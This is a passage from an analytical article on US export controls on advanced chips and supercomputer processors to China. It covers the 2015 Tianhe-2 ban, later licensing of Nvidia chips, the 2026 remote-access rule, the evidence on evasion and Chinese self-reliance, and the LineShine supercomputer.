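| Performance density (4,992 ÷ 826 mm²) | 6.04 | 6.04 | None in 2022; 5.92 in 2023 for scores from 1,600 |
| License needed for China, 2022 rule | Yes | No | |
| License needed for China, 2023 rule | Yes | Yes | |

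BIS also extended the chip controls to several dozen countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through them. The controls applied as well to chips bought abroad by companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

### Inspur, the H20 and the H200

BIS also kept adding companies to the Entity List. In March 2023 it listed Inspur, which had helped build Tianhe-2 but had stayed off the list for eight years. In March 2025 it added six Inspur subsidiaries, citing their part in developing supercomputers for the Chinese military. Listing still mattered because it covers ordinary server chips, which the performance thresholds do not cover.

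Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. This put it just below the lower tier of controls that BIS had set in 2023, which begins at a performance score of 2,400 for chips of that density. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a license anyway. According to Nvidia, the stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China, which had also been the concern in 2014. An individual letter had again come before any change to the published thresholds.

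The government then changed course and began to license the H20 in August 2025, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review, subject to conditions such as independent testing in the United States. Case-by-case review had also been the policy for the Guangzhou center until 2022. The thresholds still determined which chips needed a license, but exceeding them no longer meant that a license would probably be denied.

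### Remote access

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. After the 2022 rule, a commenter warned that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted three years later with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. A center that begins such a service after receiving the chips also needs a license, and centers that already provide the service have 90 days to get a license. BIS reviews applications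 case by case. It exempted the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, which it does not regard as the same kind of threat.

BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". That is fair as regards the customer, since a Chinese company already needed a license to put such chips in its own data center abroad. But the chips in a rented data center never belong to the Chinese customer and may never come near China, whereas in 2015 BIS was trying to keep processors out of a particular building in Guangzhou.

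In the rule, BIS also replaces its earlier term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The change is in name only, and the "SI semiconductors" in the rule are the advanced chips that BIS was already controlling.

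## What the 2015 case is said to show: evasion, domestic chips and the evidence

Commentators draw two main lessons from the Tianhe-2 case. One is that banning sales to named military buyers fails because other companies buy the chips for them. The other is that such a ban backfires because it pushes China to make its own chips. These lessons can't both be fully right, because a university that could still get all the Intel chips it wanted would have had little need for Chinese ones.

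### Did shell companies defeat the ban?

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the 2015 ban failed. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), his CSIS analysis of the October 2022 chip rule, he accepts that the ban ended direct sales by American companies to the Chinese military but calls it "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies. He writes that NUDT has since built world-leading supercomputers that still use Intel's latest Xeon chips.

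NUDT did keep buying American goods after 2015 under a second name, but that name was a translation of its own, which is a much simpler trick than a network of shell companies. The Xeon claim is harder to check because Allen does not name the machines. The best-known candidate, Tianhe-2A, is an upgrade of Tianhe-2 that kept Xeon processors, but they were the 2013 model that NUDT had used before any restriction, so they are not evidence of evasion. Newer Xeons would be evidence, and Allen's wording suggests that he had a machine with them in mind.

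"Completely ineffective" also overstates what happened in Guangzhou. Tianhe-2 contained 48,000 Xeon Phi coprocessors, and its operators wanted many more. If intermediaries could have supplied that many chips, the operators probably would not have waited until 2017 for a Chinese accelerator. The ban seems to have worked against one very large order that both Intel and the US government knew about. Small purchases of ordinary server chips, which many dealers sell, would have been much harder to stop.

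Allen attributes the country-wide controls of 2022 to this failure. He says military-civil fusion convinced the Biden administration that it could not sell chips to Chinese companies and still keep them from China's military. BIS also gave this reason for the wider controls, but it did not say that the 2015 ban had failed.

### What the Chinese military's purchase records show

The Chinese military's own purchase records are better evidence of how it gets American chips. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 66,000 records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. It identifies 24 contracts for a total of 97 "AI chips", meaning graphics processors and other high-end chips suitable for training AI systems.

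American companies, mainly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of the 97 chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea had made them. CSET also looked for orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies, including Sugon, Hygon and Phytium, but reported finding none.

Seven Chinese intermediaries had won the contracts, and BIS had listed none of them. CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export license from any government. The study therefore showed that the Chinese military could get American chips without anyone breaking the rules. This is more awkward for a policy based on lists than violations of the 2015 ban would have been, and the study found no such violations.

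The sample is small, though, and covers a single year. It includes only public contracts, and classified purchases could look different, as eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report* pointed out. Ninety-seven chips are far too few for a supercomputer, so the study cannot show whether NUDT or the listed centers could have obtained thousands.

CSET has since studied much larger sets of records. Its *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, of which only 338 won more than one. Most of the contracts were not for chips, but the number of suppliers explains why CSET had compared a crackdown on the military's intermediaries to "whack-a-mole", because officials would have to list more than a thousand organizations.

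A second set consists of requests for proposals, in which the military describes what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of these from the same two years. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reported hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for instance, a military research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

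A request does not prove that anyone delivered the chips. McFaul and Bresnick write that they cannot assess how many American chips the Chinese military uses, and that many of the documents require domestic technology. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) goes further, describing continued purchases based on more than 3,800 military and government records. It traces a network of 374 organizations, including military units, universities, shell companies and commercial dealers. Costello's employer, WireScreen, sells business data, so it has a commercial interest in showing what such records can reveal.

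### Purchases by listed institutions in 2026

Two news investigations in November 2026 covered institutions that BIS had listed by name. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) covered the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which has been on the Entity List since 2021. Baptista's Reuters report, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), covered Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been listed since 2001.

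| Institution and date | Purchase | Price in yuan | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan center, June 2026 (Radio Free Asia) | "One batch" of RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers | 148,500 | How many; which version of the card |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, October 2026 (Baptista) | Two H200 chips | 874,700 | How the chips reached the Chinese seller |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, January 2026 (Baptista) | Two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | 882,700 in total | Where the servers are |
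| Northwestern Polytechnical, April 2026 (Baptista) | Computing services using at least 24 A100 chips | 375,000 | Where the servers are |

The Jinan purchase is the weaker of the two cases. It was worth about $22,000, enough for only a few desktop machines and graphics cards. Nvidia makes a version of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market, and the announcement does not specify which version the center was buying. Chinese customers can also buy the DGX Spark openly. The purchase is still a problem because the center is on the Entity List.

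The university's two H200s went to its management school, which seems an unlikely place for weapons research. For almost the price of the two chips, the university had also rented access to servers with eight H200s under each of two contracts, for work on AI models. The rented service with 24 A100s was for simulating structures and fluid flow, which is much closer to the work that worried US officials about Tianhe-2, though such simulations also have many civilian uses.

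Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that other universities had bought restricted chips or rented access to them. According to CNN, quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), at least six listed universities had reported buying such chips in recent years.

These findings support Allen's view that a listing does not stop small purchases through domestic suppliers. They also weaken his case for replacing lists with country-wide controls. In 2020 the military's suppliers had probably bought their chips legally. By 2026 the A100 and H200 needed a license for any buyer in China, yet a listed university could still find both on the domestic market. Country-wide controls make more of these sales illegal, which probably raises their cost, but resellers can violate them too.

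How many chips get past the controls matters more than whether any do, and public records give only a minimum. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers were probably bringing large volumes of AI chips into China. That is a much more serious failure than two chips in a management school, and it concerns the country-wide controls, not the list.

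### Did the ban speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The other lesson drawn from the case is that restrictions accelerate China's drive for self-reliance. Horst Simon and Jack Dongarra predicted this in 2015, and Chinese experts repeated the prediction after the 2019 listings, according to Chen's *US blacklisting of China's supercomputing giants 'will only accelerate self-reliance drive'*. Xinhua reported in 2015 that Simon also expected foreign customers to come to see American manufacturers as less reliable.

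Tianhe-2A is the best evidence that the ban sped up Chinese work on processors. NUDT designed the Matrix-2000, the accelerator that replaced the Xeon Phi chips, so the ban changed what went into the machine. The ban also delayed the upgrade and made the machine somewhat slower than it would have been. In 2017 HPCwire reported a planned peak of 94 petaflops, while the Intel upgrade would have brought more than 110 in 2015.

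Sunway TaihuLight, which people also cite, is a much weaker example. It used only Chinese processors and took first place in the TOP500 ranking in June 2016 with 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. That was sixteen months after the listing, and designing a new processor and building a machine around it usually takes longer. An earlier Sunway computer in Jinan had already run on Chinese processors in 2011. BIS did not list the Wuxi center that houses TaihuLight until 2021, so the center could still have bought Xeon chips in 2015.

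The FT-1500 processor and the founding of Phytium also predate the listing, so the ban did not start these programs, though it may have brought them more money or a tighter deadline.

Allen has also argued against the general claim that export controls backfire. In 2022 he accepted the reasoning that a ban on Nvidia's chips alone would send Chinese customers to Chinese designers, but he argued that the October rule prevented this by also restricting design software, factory equipment and the parts used to make that equipment. The 2015 ban did far less to hold back Chinese chipmaking, so if export controls backfire anywhere, they should have done so in that case.

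By 2025 Allen was more critical of the claim. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that it was "simply wrong" to say that controls by themselves always speed up Chinese production. He cited China's rapid gains in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States had applied no export controls. He said controls had clearly increased China's desire to replace American technology, but that success also depends on how hard the technology is to make.

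Allen dated the increase in desire to April 2018, when Washington acted against the telecoms company ZTE. He said Chinese leaders saw this as the turning point, which does not support the argument for 2015. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign, involving more than 800 people, to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls applied to it yet. A ban can therefore influence companies it does not cover. But the 2015 listing probably sent a much weaker signal than the action against ZTE, because it went unnoticed for seven weeks and drew a muted first reaction in China.

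Other analysts doubt that another ban would add much to China's chip effort. Ryan Fedasiuk, the lead author of the 2022 CSET study, told the news site FedScoop that China was already spending so much on chips that its effort seemed "dialed up to 11". Bresnick (2026) argued in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China expects Washington to cut off its supply at any time and will keep subsidizing its own industry however strict the controls are. This is a good argument about controls in 2026 but is less convincing for 2015, when China had fewer reasons to expect a cutoff and the Tianhe-2 decision may have been one of the first.

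### LineShine

In June 2026 a Chinese computer led the TOP500 for the first time since TaihuLight. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops, about 65 times Tianhe-2's speed in 2013. The fastest American machine, El Capitan, reached 1.809 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). TOP500 (2026) still ranked LineShine first in November.

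LineShine uses a Chinese-designed processor called the LX2 and no graphics chips. Dividing the published totals gives 45,360 processors, each with a peak of about 60 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, roughly three times the figure for Nvidia's A100. However, TOP500 does not name the factory that manufactured the LX2 or the equipment used to make it.

LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs both the Guangzhou and Shenzhen centers, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). The head of a center that lost access to Intel chips in 2015 has thus built the world's fastest computer without them. But BIS listed the Shenzhen center in 2021 and restricted advanced chips for all of China in 2022, so LineShine's designers had much more recent reasons to avoid American parts.

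Chinese officials present the machine as proof of independence. A Shenzhen official spoke of "complete self-reliance", and Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* interpreted the announcement as a deliberate statement that American restrictions had failed. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) also referred to "severe technological blockades", but traced China's determination to the 1980s, when, it said, imported high-performance computers had to be kept in glass rooms and foreign staff held the keys. Neither that article nor Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) mentioned the 2015 listing.

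LineShine is also less impressive as an AI machine. The TOP500 ranking measures calculations on 64-bit numbers, while a related test, HPL-MxP, lets a computer do much of the work with the shorter numbers used in AI. In June LineShine came fourth on that test with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. Aurora, an American machine less than half as fast as LineShine on the main ranking, also did better. Experts told Reuters that the result might be better evidence of Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its place in the AI race (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

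AI also needs far more chips. A country can take first place in the TOP500 with fewer than 50,000 processors. Bresnick cites an estimate that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, yet puts their combined computing capacity at less than 1 percent of what Huawei's American competitors produce. China has therefore overcome the shortage of processors for a few very large scientific machines that the 2015 ban created, but not the shortage of AI chips that the later controls are meant to create.

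### The case in writing on compute governance

The debate over these controls is part of compute governance, the study of how governments might steer AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. Allen's 2022 paper cites the Tianhe-2 case as an example of why controls on military buyers fail. It discusses the case in only a few sentences, and most of its argument concerns the chip industry in 2022.

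CSET reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier, using purchase records from 2020. Its summary of *Silicon Twist* recommends controls based on the technical features of chips instead of on who buys them, and does not mention Tianhe-2. CSET also wanted the United States to act together with Taiwan and South Korea, and warned that a full embargo on chips would alienate US partners and endanger US industry. The October 2022 rule followed the advice on technical features, but the United States imposed it alone.

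McFaul and Bresnick add an argument for wider controls that has no counterpart in the 2015 case. The Chinese military now asks for systems built on commercial AI models such as DeepSeek's, which the company trained on American-designed chips. A military unit can use such a model without buying a restricted chip, so even a complete and perfectly enforced list of military buyers would not stop it from benefiting from those chips.
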